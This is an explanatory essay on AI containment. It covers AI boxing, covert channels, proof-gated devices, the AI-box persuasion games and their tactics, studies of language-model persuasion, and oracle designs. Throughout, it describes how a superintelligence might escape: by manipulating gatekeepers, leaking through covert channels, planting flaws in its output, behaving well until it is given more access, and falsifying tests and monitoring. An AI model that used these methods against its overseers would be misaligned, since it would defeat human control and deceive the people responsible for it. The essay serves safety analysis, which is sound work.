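# Arguments that superintelligence cannot be contained, and whether they apply to devices that demand safety proofs

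## Confining an AI and gating the devices it could use

AI confinement means restricting what an AI system can send to, receive from and do in the outside world. The AI runs in a "box", typically a computer cut off from every network, and people outside decide what goes in and what comes out. For decades, some researchers have proposed confinement as the sensible way to handle an AI far more capable than its makers, while others have replied that no box could contain one. A more recent proposal leaves the AI unrestricted and instead restricts the equipment it could use to do damage, such as DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run further AIs. Each device would have a proof gate, hardware that carries out a command only if a valid proof shows that the command meets a stated rule. Whether the well-known arguments against the box also apply to the gate is a separate and harder question.

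A box controls what passes between one AI and the outside world, while a gate controls what one device will do for anyone, whether the command comes from an AI, a terrorist or a careless technician. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers a terrorist group that has an AI design a lethal virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the result by drone. A box can interrupt this plot only at the design step, and only if the group is relying on the AI inside the box and the design has not yet leaked. Gates would act on the later steps, no matter who had drawn up the plan. The synthesiser would not run without a proof that its product is safe, and the drone would not fly without a proof about the flight. But gates would not prevent the misuse of an older synthesiser that lacks one, or harm that needs no machinery, such as talking somebody into a crime.

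An actuator is any device that turns a command into a physical or digital effect, such as a motor or a chip running code. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do some things no individual can but are much worse than a person at others, such as holding a conversation. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use boxing, containment and confinement interchangeably, as does most of the literature. A gatekeeper is a person with the power to release a boxed AI. The role comes from a dialogue that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2002, in which one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single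 channel to the original programmers, and the other doubts the programmers more than the hardware.

### The confinement problem in computer security

Computer scientists were trying to confine programs long before any AI needed confining. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The operating system can already stop the program from reading anything else. The problem is whether it can also stop the program from passing the customer's data to the program's owner.

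Lampson lists several ways a program can leak a customer's data to its owner. The most obvious are to keep the data until the owner next calls the program, or to write them to a file. The owner also receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the sum charged can encode a few bits. If the system prevents one program from writing a file while another is reading it, a program can signal by opening and closing a file, because a second program can test whether the file is in use. With three such files, one for the data and two to signal "sent" and "received", it can pass out a message of any length, one bit at a time. A program can also vary how much it computes and uses the disk, while a cooperating program on the same machine measures how the system's speed changes. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect on performance,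 provided it is not zero.

He used "covert channel" only for cases like the last one. Later writers also apply the term to the file trick. In this wider and more useful sense, a covert channel is any route that carries information out of a confined system but wasn't designed for communication.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough to prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical", since even sharing a processor involves the operating system and so opens a channel. He preferred to let the customer determine everything that enters the channels. The customer works out the bill in advance from the owner's published terms, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk accesses until its effect on the machine matches what the customer specified. If that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a cap on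 the rate of leakage. Lampson admitted that nobody was likely to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Two years later Steven Lipner was more pessimistic about the overhead. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close the storage and billing channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

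Lampson's remedy fits an AI badly, largely regardless of how clever the AI is. His customer could fix the bill in advance because a bill is predictable, but people who ask an AI a question cannot fix the answer in advance because they do not know it. A box with a useful AI in it therefore has at least one output channel whose contents its keepers cannot set themselves, and people read that output. The keepers also have a different aim from Lampson, who was protecting the customer's secrets from the program's owner. They are protecting everyone else from what the AI might send out, such as a design, an argument, or a copy of its own code.

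Lampson also mentioned, but did not pursue, a second way the program might injure its customer, which was by not doing what its owner had advertised. He saw no general technical solution "short of program certification", but this did not worry him much, because a customer who receives wrong outputs has evidence and can claim restitution. Restitution would be of little use if the injury were an epidemic. A proof gate in effect addresses this second kind of injury. It requires certification before a device acts, and does not try to stop information from escaping.

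### Finding a proof and checking one

The certificate is a mathematical proof, and the approach depends on the fact that proofs can be very hard to find but easy to check. Factoring is a simple example. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime number in order, and would fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, which works. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found.

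The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, did this on a heroic scale with 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Earlier calculations by Édouard Lucas had indicated that the number was not prime, but by a method that gives no factors. Cole sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers for a factor and found none. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, because x² − y² always splits into (x − y)(x + y). (The trick works on the small example too: 8,051 is 90² − 7².) After more sifting he arrived at 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783², and so at

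193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Anyone can check that line by hand. According to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, a computer now finds the factors in a few seconds. The effort needed to find them therefore depends heavily on who is looking, but the answer is as correct as it was in 1903.

Proofs about devices also require a specification and a proof checker. The specification is the formal rule that the device must be proved to satisfy. For a delivery drone, the rule might be that the aircraft never leaves a given area or rises above a given height. The proof checker is a small program that mechanically confirms that each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath system that is 300 lines of Python and can check any proof from the standard axioms of mathematics in time proportional to the proof's length.

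Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of a hundred symbols, about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far too many to search blindly. A prover that can work out how to split the job into two halves of fifty symbols has only 2<sup>50</sup> + 2<sup>50</sup> strings to search, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. That is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be good at finding proofs. The checker reads the same hundred symbols however the proof was found.

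Nobody therefore has to trust the prover. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, turned this into a working method called proof-carrying code. The kernel, the core of an operating system, publishes a safety policy. A stranger who wants to run a program inside the kernel supplies it with a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. If a malicious stranger tampers with the program, the proof or both, either the check fails and the program does not run, or the check succeeds and the program still obeys the policy. Tegmark and Omohundro would likewise let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and would keep the specification under human control.

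AI models have recently served as untrusted provers in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs, produced by their AI models, that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different, a question that dates from 1979. Both companies published versions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Anthropic released its proof before any human mathematician had gone through it, according to RBC-Ukraine's news report *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Both proofs still need independent analysis by experts, but a computer can check the steps before anyone understands the argument. Someone also has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one intended, and a specification for a drone needs the same care.

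Is the gap between finding and checking a permanent fact? Nobody knows. Whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick method of solution is the famous P versus NP question, and it remains open. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) illustrates it with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking and checking a full one takes seconds. A gate, though, does not need finding to be hard. If an AI could produce proofs instantly, safe commands would go through with less delay, and unsafe ones would be no better off, because a false statement has no proof for anyone to find. (This takes for granted that the axioms are consistent and the checker is correct.)

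### The adversary, and three arguments against boxes

Arguments about containment go wrong when they assume a weaker AI in defending a box than in attacking one. This section therefore assumes the same adversary throughout, a superintelligence that wants to escape or do harm and that plans, persuades and finds flaws better than any human. Babcock and colleagues match such abilities to methods of escape. Planning and hacking together let the AI escape through security holes, skill with technology adds leaks that nobody had thought of, and social manipulation works on the staff. Tegmark and Omohundro add bribery and blackmail to persuasion. It is also prudent to assume that the AI knows the rules of every gate. Babcock and colleagues observe that a box's operators have some hope of hiding information from the AI inside it. However, a gate that expects outsiders to supply proofs has to publish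 what they must prove.

Logic and physics still constrain a superintelligent AI, which, in Tegmark and Omohundro's words, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". This offers less protection than it may appear to, because engineers prove theorems about a model of physics, and the model may leave out something the AI can use. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI could make ordinary components act as radios by creating and detecting interference. This would be consistent with the laws of physics but violate the designers' assumption that a machine without a radio cannot transmit.

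Difficulty alone does not constrain a superintelligence. Most cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, which is a much weaker guarantee than impossibility. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A gate that relies on a digital signature may look from outside like one that relies on a proof, but a mathematical discovery could let someone forge the signature.

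Critics of boxing a superintelligence make three classic arguments. The argument from persuasion is that a box is only as secure as the people who can open it, and a superintelligence would persuade one of them to do so. Yudkowsky, who acted out this scenario with volunteers, put it as "Humans are not secure." The argument from leaks is that every real box has openings its builders missed, and a mind better than theirs at finding them will find one. The argument from computability is that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether running it would cause harm, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

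Critics made all three arguments against confining an AI, and each applies differently to a gate on a device. An AI cannot persuade a proof checker, but it might persuade the people who write the checker's specifications, build its hardware and decide which devices must have it. A gate does not have to keep information in, so a covert channel out of the AI does not defeat it, but gates are physical objects with flaws of their own, and the world would need a great many of them. A gate can also block anything that lacks a proof, including things that are safe, so it does not have to decide every case. How much useful work would get through is an open question.

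## The claim that a confined AI would talk its way out

Early proposals to box an AI usually included a plan for letting it out. In a mailing-list message of July 2002, Yudkowsky summed up the idea as keeping the AI confined until it had convinced its makers that it was friendly. Such a plan needs a gatekeeper who is willing to be convinced, and the argument from persuasion is that the AI could exploit that willingness to escape. Yudkowsky thought that a mind both faster and better than a human one could "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The gatekeeper would then want to let the AI out, so it would not have to trick anyone into pressing the wrong button.

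The natural reply is that a gatekeeper can always say no. People who gave this reply tended to add that they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would change their minds, and Yudkowsky attacked this reasoning. Failing to think of a persuasive argument is weak evidence that none exists, particularly if a much more intelligent mind will be looking for one. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot name the move that will beat him, but he can be fairly sure that there is one. The comparison is imperfect, since a chess player has to keep finding new moves and a gatekeeper can just keep saying no. The central question is whether a gatekeeper would still be psychologically able to refuse after hours or months of conversation with a superintelligence.

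A gatekeeper could decide in advance never to release the AI. But then he would no longer be judging whether it is safe, and his employers could replace him with a box that cannot be opened. The argument from persuasion therefore applies most strongly when the keepers intend to open the box one day. Even with a permanently sealed box, they would still read the AI's answers and might act on them.

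### The game and its rules

There was no superintelligence to test in 2002, so Yudkowsky played the part of one in private text chats, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He would pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI confined. The only rules were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) then announced both games and linked to a fuller protocol, which he said he had followed voluntarily each time. Later players have mostly started from that protocol.

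Under the protocol, the two players communicate only by text, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours. He must decide on the release alone, without consulting friends or a committee. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The AI player does not win by tricking him into typing the words, or by getting him to accept the blueprint for a nanotechnology factory that a real AI could use to escape. Afterwards the players announce only the result, unless both agree to say more.

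Some of these rules favor the gatekeeper. He can resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and he can drop out of character. He also knows that his opponent is a human with a couple of hours to spend. Other rules favor the AI player, who decides the outcome of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and within the game the cure is real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. A real gatekeeper would spend that week sleeping, talking to colleagues and cooling off, none of which he can do in the game. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, but left other people to try them.

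Yudkowsky also defended the secrecy. He wrote that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. Without knowing what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else "to know the human root password".

### What happened in the games

Russell and McFadzean both let Yudkowsky out. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to do the same, and he played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three releases in five games. He then stopped, saying that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He also said that he had bribed nobody and had won "the hard way". A commenter under *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) repeated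 this assurance to a doubter.

The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game later said he had decided beforehand not to care about the money, because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a serious reason to win beyond the game itself, and he still favoured boxing an AI where it made sense.

Other people have also played the AI. According to *AI Boxing*, a page on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. He got out in many of them, but not all.

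The fullest accounts come from a player who calls himself Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September he reported a win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He talked the AI player into giving up when he was gatekeeper, and as the AI he beat SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won all his earlier games and lost $40 on this one. SoundLogic had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1 per cent, then raised it to 10 per cent after hearing about his previous games.

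Tuxedage had researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality and scripted 30 to 40 lines of attack, from logical arguments to emotional blackmail, though he expected to have time for eight at most. He delivered them fast so that SoundLogic could not consider each one carefully. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper type "k" after every message while reading something else, but Tuxedage had changed the rules in his own favor by requiring the gatekeeper to pay attention and respond.

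In the discussion under the report, a reader asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision. After a fair bit of thought, he said he didn't. He would not call it a momentary lapse, because it had lasted quite a while, and he suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase". This shows that a gatekeeper can give in without being lastingly convinced. That would hardly reassure the guardians of a real AI, since a temporary change of mind is enough to release it and the release may be impossible to undo. But it does suggest that a compulsory delay between deciding to open a box and opening it would help a good deal, at least against human persuaders.

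In the same discussion, Tuxedage said that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, and he called such wins "the exception rather than the norm". He had evidently not counted Corwin's. He began his advice to gatekeepers by saying that they should win by default.

Tuxedage lost his next two games, which supported what he had said. He had many challengers and chose the highest bidders, who each paid $300 to play and would owe another $750 if they let him out. He had rated his chances of winning at 90 per cent against the first, Alexei, and 85 per cent against the second, who stayed anonymous. Alexei had negotiated a rule change that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people died for each day of delay, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died. The anonymous gatekeeper held out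 for five hours. He had studied Tuxedage's earlier reports, knew how much Tuxedage relied on scripts, and deceived him to disrupt his play.

Even so, both gatekeepers said they had come close to giving in, and Alexei believed he would have lost under the original rules. Tuxedage could not say whether he had beaten SoundLogic by skill or by luck. He later had a record of three wins and three losses.

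In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra, who played the AI. Datawitch had believed that a real superintelligence would get out, but thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability. Ra knew Datawitch well, and they played for no money. After about four hours, Datawitch was exhausted and typed that the AI was released. The game's secrecy rule prevents Datawitch from revealing what Ra said.

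AI players have written up their defeats too. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a new strategy that one player devised simply because the challenge was interesting. It failed, though the player wondered whether it might have worked on a different gatekeeper. Another losing player faced a gatekeeper who acted like a government office, citing regulations and checking with colleagues until time ran out. By then, the "AI" had obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and permission to release nanobots it had designed into the atmosphere. The protocol counts this as a victory for the gatekeeper, although a real AI that could get so much by asking would hardly need to be let out.

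### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky rightly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but an anecdote can refute a sufficiently rash claim. Some people said they could not be persuaded because they could not imagine what would persuade them, and then a human persuaded them by typing. Alexei likewise concluded, from a game he had won, that being unable to think of a convincing argument was a terrible way to estimate how likely he was to be convinced.

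This assumes that the reports are honest and that the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would also work in a real laboratory, both of which are hard to check because of the secrecy. One commenter under Datawitch's account pointed out that gatekeepers might only have agreed to say that they had let the AI out, perhaps for a bribe, or because they wanted other people to worry more about AI. Wanting to raise concern could lead someone to lose a game on purpose, but it would not be a reason to release a real AI. Tuxedage dealt with part of the problem by having a former opponent read the logs of his win and confirm that he had broken no rules.

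At least one pair of players has published a log of their game. It appeared in 2015, with a gap that they filled from memory. Beforehand, the gatekeeper put his chance of losing at zero. The AI player argued mainly that it was cruel to keep a feeling creature shut up, then wondered aloud whether its makers had already put it through the same conversation many times and wiped its memory. The gatekeeper lost track of his arguments for keeping it in and gave way after two hours and thirty-two minutes, without noticing that the agreed deadline had passed two minutes earlier. The log shows a kind man becoming confused, rather than an argument that would work on anyone, which makes it less eerie than the secret games but possibly more worrying.

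The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who advocated boxing and who said they could not imagine losing. Many later players came from LessWrong, whose members may be unusually willing to accept an argument's conclusion, whatever it is, as one of them suggested in a comment on Tuxedage's report. Some games also go unreported. A commenter who had won "predictably" as gatekeeper, and had never reported it, wondered how many others had done the same. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many games people have played.

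Gatekeepers seem less likely to release the AI when they have more money at stake, although the evidence is only eight games, five of Yudkowsky's and three that Tuxedage played as the AI in September 2013. Gatekeepers released the AI in all three games with $40 or less at stake. They released it in only one of the five games with much more at stake, and that gatekeeper had decided to ignore the money. Two readers of Datawitch's account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them open the box. A player with better than one chance in eleven of winning would profit from such a bet on average, but one person who replied declined because he expected to lose. A real gatekeeper might believe that he was protecting everyone alive, which should make him harder to persuade than $10,000 would, but he would also face something much more persuasive than Tuxedage.

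The games are therefore fairly good evidence that some people can be persuaded, but very weak evidence that everyone can be. Yudkowsky's broader claim also requires that persuasive power keep rising with intelligence, and that enough of it can overcome anyone's resistance. Both may be true, but a contest between two humans can't establish them. Another of Datawitch's readers remarked that prisoners talk to their guards every day and very seldom talk their way out, but prisoners are not superintelligent, so this comparison also proves less than it seems to.

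An attacker may not need the stronger claim, however. Suppose that a hundred people take turns guarding a box, that any of them can open it, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of giving in during his turn. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63.

This box probably fails even though a gatekeeper has a 99 per cent chance of resisting. If three much weaker keepers, each with a 10 per cent chance of giving in, must all agree before the box opens, and if they too are independent, the probability of release is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. They would not be independent in practice, because they would hear arguments from the same AI, and the first to give in might start to persuade the others. Still, the risk evidently depends a great deal on how the keepers are arranged and how much the AI can say to them (some designs would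 allow it only yes or no). "Humans are not secure" is a good objection to a box with one gatekeeper and an open chat window, but it needs more support against better designs.

### What controlled experiments have measured

Researchers can now use language models to measure machine persuasion directly. Unlike the box games, these experiments have control groups and large samples. But their participants were usually giving opinions about public policy, and none had been told to guard anything.

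*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of persuasion experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the leading models of the time shifted opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained.

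Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model went with a gain of about 1.6 points, so a millionfold increase would add fewer than 10 points if the trend continued. That seems far short of the power to take over a mind. But the trend is a poor guide to superintelligence, because how persuasive an AI becomes also depends heavily on what its makers, or the AI itself, try to improve. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. Training a model specifically to persuade also helped.

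The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Some psychological techniques, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. As with Tuxedage's barrage, a listener who receives twenty-five factual claims in ten minutes cannot check them.

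The evidence conflicts on how much tailoring arguments to the listener helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model personal information added less than half a point on average. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had earlier reported a far larger effect in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment in which 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side were 81.7 per cent higher than with a human debater. (Starting from even odds, that means going from 50 per cent to a little under 65.) Without the information, the odds were 21.3 per cent higher, which was not statistically significant. Tuxedage said that he tailored a high proportion of his arguments to SoundLogic.

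*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI models are already more persuasive than people, at least in typed conversation. Its experiments randomly paired members of the public with an AI or a human persuader, and the humans included elite debaters, some of whom had received coaching. Most of the conversations were about British policy, but in one experiment the persuaders tried to get people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. This is closer to what a boxed AI would attempt, since it would have to get someone to act and not just change their opinion. Yudkowsky had to ask his readers to imagine a machine that argued better than he did, and these results make such a machine easier to imagine.

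Unlike most of these participants, a gatekeeper would know that the AI was trying to persuade him. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much such knowledge helps. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot about policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade. People who received no notice shifted by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content came from an AI made no difference, presumably because almost everybody had realised that already. A third group read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. They shifted by 6.3 points, half as much, but still toward the chatbot's position.

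Another team got about the same figure with American participants, a different warning and different models. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that models can have instructions to persuade and may present evidence selectively. The warning reduced the change in belief by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra protection.

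A gatekeeper would know from the start that the AI wanted to get out, but he might not recognise which remark was persuading him. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants. Some shoppers were explicitly warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. Only 35.1 per cent of these shoppers could correctly say afterwards which products it had promoted. When the researchers revealed the chatbot's purpose to people who had picked a book, the great majority kept the book.

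In one respect, these experiments are far from a test of whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. The participants had no training and no duty to resist, and they had little or nothing to lose by changing their minds. Moving from 40 to 46 on a question about housing is much easier than doing something you believed an hour earlier would be catastrophic. But most of the conversations lasted around ten minutes, and the models were far from superintelligent. A boxed AI might have months with the same few people, and could learn from each failure.

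The averages also don't show how the shifts were distributed, which the owner of a box would most want to know. A mean shift of 6 points could arise because everyone moved by 6, in which case no gatekeeper with a firm resolve would come close to releasing anything. It could also arise because 6 people in a hundred moved from 0 to 100 and the other 94 did not move. A single gatekeeper picked at random from those hundred people would then have a 6 per cent chance of opening the box after one conversation.

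## Attempts to build a leakproof box, and why critics expect leaks

Even if the gatekeepers never give in, the AI could escape, or send out something harmful, through a hole in the box itself. The engineer Eric Drexler was among the first to suggest that people could confine machines more capable than themselves and safely study and use their output. Yampolskiy reported in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) that most researchers who considered the idea thought nobody could maintain such confinement.

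One reason critics expect leaks is speed. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked at home, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within some years, as the prisoner experiences them, he would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. But the prisoner knows what sort of creatures his masters are, and they listen to him. A designer might try to take away both of these advantages.

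### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a box with neither advantage. He suggested developing the first advanced AIs inside simulated worlds. An AI could do as it liked in its own world but could not act directly on ours. People would watch it in many different environments before deciding whether to give it any access to our world. Ideally the simulation would be leakproof, meaning that its laws would make it impossible for anything inside to get out.

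Chalmers added that information must not leak in either. An AI that had read human texts could learn a good deal about human psychology, and could then behave in ways that would make its observers want to release it, even if they never talked to it. The designers would also have to avoid leaving hints that somebody had designed its world, though Chalmers suspected that a superintelligence would find some anyway.

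He concluded that a perfectly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase that Yampolskiy's survey quotes. His reason has little to do with engineering. An AI that is useful, or even interesting, must affect people somehow, and at the very least they have to observe it. Observing it lets information pass from the simulation into the real world. Nobody could observe a perfectly leakproof system, so nobody would have a reason to build one.

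The argument is sound, but it shows only that a useful box must leak something, though the leak may be tiny. To conclude that the AI would escape, Chalmers also had to assume that a superintelligence could make its observers do what it wanted through whatever they saw. He believed this, and thought that such an AI would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He was more hopeful about confining earlier and weaker systems, though, and he still recommended virtual worlds because he thought them almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

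Since 2010, AI development has moved away from meeting his condition about information leaking in. Developers now train their leading models on huge amounts of human writing, so the models contain a great deal of information about human psychology before anyone puts them in a box. Somebody could perhaps build an AI without any information about people, but it would be poor at most of the work people now want from AI.

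### Opening the box in stages

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated Chalmers's problem as one of computer security. He defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge have authorised the exchange. This exception means that a box can have an output channel and still work, as long as nothing else gets through, whereas Chalmers's condition fails as soon as anybody observes what is inside.

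The keepers must then decide how much communication to authorise. Yampolskiy sorted communication into levels by how much information passes, from none, through yes-or-no answers and short texts, to free conversation. The keepers start near the strict end and allow more in stages. According to Babcock, Yampolskiy and colleagues, the scheme also includes a way of communicating that resists steganography (hiding one message inside another) and a class of "safe questions", which are roughly those that people could have answered without a superintelligence. Such questions are still useful, because people might have needed decades to answer them and have some hope of checking the answers. But this class leaves out the questions that most need a superintelligence, which are the ones people could not have answered.

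The stages have a weakness too, because good behaviour on a narrow channel is evidence that the AI is safe only if an unsafe AI would have behaved differently. An AI that wanted a wider channel would have good reason to behave well until it got one. Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe AI to falsify tests and monitoring to make researchers think it is safe.

Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefited from the superintelligence. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. That delay is worth having if somebody uses it and nobody else runs a similar AI without a box in the meantime.

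### An AI that only answers questions

Bostrom proposed a design called an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. It has no limbs or machinery, and people communicate with it only through text. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the idea at length, and Armstrong assessed the possible precautions in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

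Armstrong doesn't think a box makes an oracle safe. The oracle could talk its way out, as Yudkowsky did in the AI-box games. It could also supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off, whatever it did. Fixing leaks would not prevent that last outcome, because every answer would have gone through the proper channel to people who wanted it.

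He nevertheless argues that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. A well-designed box removes the many ways an AI with a factory could physically escape. The designers also have less to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free agent to have different values, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

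This agreement would help less than it seems, because "stay in its box" is hard to state precisely. Armstrong himself points out that a rule for the oracle has to define the oracle. That presumably includes the machine, any copy of its code, any slightly modified copy, any program that behaves similarly, and any collection of programs that together do so, and somebody has to define each of those phrases exactly.

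Physical precautions might include keeping the oracle in a metal cage that blocks radio waves and contains either inert gas or a vacuum. The cage might sit inside a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off. Armstrong trusts simple barriers more than sophisticated ones, because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

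Other precautions restrict what the oracle can say or learn. The keepers can limit its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and can reset it after each run to prevent some kinds of long-term plan. Armstrong expects restricting its inputs to help less, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and the keepers could not calculate how much they had revealed.

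He also suggests checking a random sample of answers. The keepers ask only questions that they could eventually answer themselves. After the oracle replies, they pick perhaps a thousand answers to verify, and the oracle cannot tell beforehand which ones they will pick. If all thousand are right, the keepers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand of its answers are wrong. That would be an excellent record for a human adviser, but an oracle that wanted to do harm might need only one lie. If it lies once in a million answers, a sample of a thousand has one chance in a thousand of including the lie.

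Another check is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then work only if they all told the same one. Armstrong has less faith in leaving something forbidden within an oracle's reach to see whether it takes it. He thinks this test is useful early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

He expected little from further work on walls or checks and more from research on an oracle's goals. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) later designed an oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read its answer. On randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it against what actually happens. The oracle earns a score only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. The design works only with an AI whose sole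 goal is its score, and it would not restrain one that already had the goal of getting out.

### What ten answers can carry

Restricting the AI's answers is the one precaution with an exact guarantee. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so an AI that answers ten such questions can choose from at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 messages. If its keepers instead ask for the blueprint of a medical device and receive a one-megabyte file, the AI has sent eight million bits. The number of possible files of that size has about 2.4 million digits.

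The limit holds however intelligent the AI is, because it depends only on the number of possible sequences of answers. Ten bits cannot contain a copy of the AI's code, the genome of a virus or a speech. The keepers could write down in advance what they would do after each of the 1,024 sequences and consider whether they would regret any of those actions. Forty questions would allow about a trillion sequences, too many for them to review.

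But the number of possible messages does not limit how much harm one of them can do. If the keepers ask whether a new vaccine is safe, a false "yes" is only one bit, but it could lead them to give the vaccine to a hundred million people. Armstrong likewise says that limiting an oracle's output does not stop it from manipulating people through the content of its answers. The harm from one answer depends on the most dangerous thing the keepers are prepared to do because of it. A cautious keeper would therefore ask only questions for which acting on either answer would be tolerable, and would have to judge what was tolerable without the AI's help.

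Small amounts of information also add up. If the AI gives ten one-bit answers a day, it sends 10,000 bits in a thousand days, enough for about 200 words of ordinary text. Resetting it after each run makes a long message harder to send because the AI forgets what it has already said, but its keepers still remember the earlier answers.

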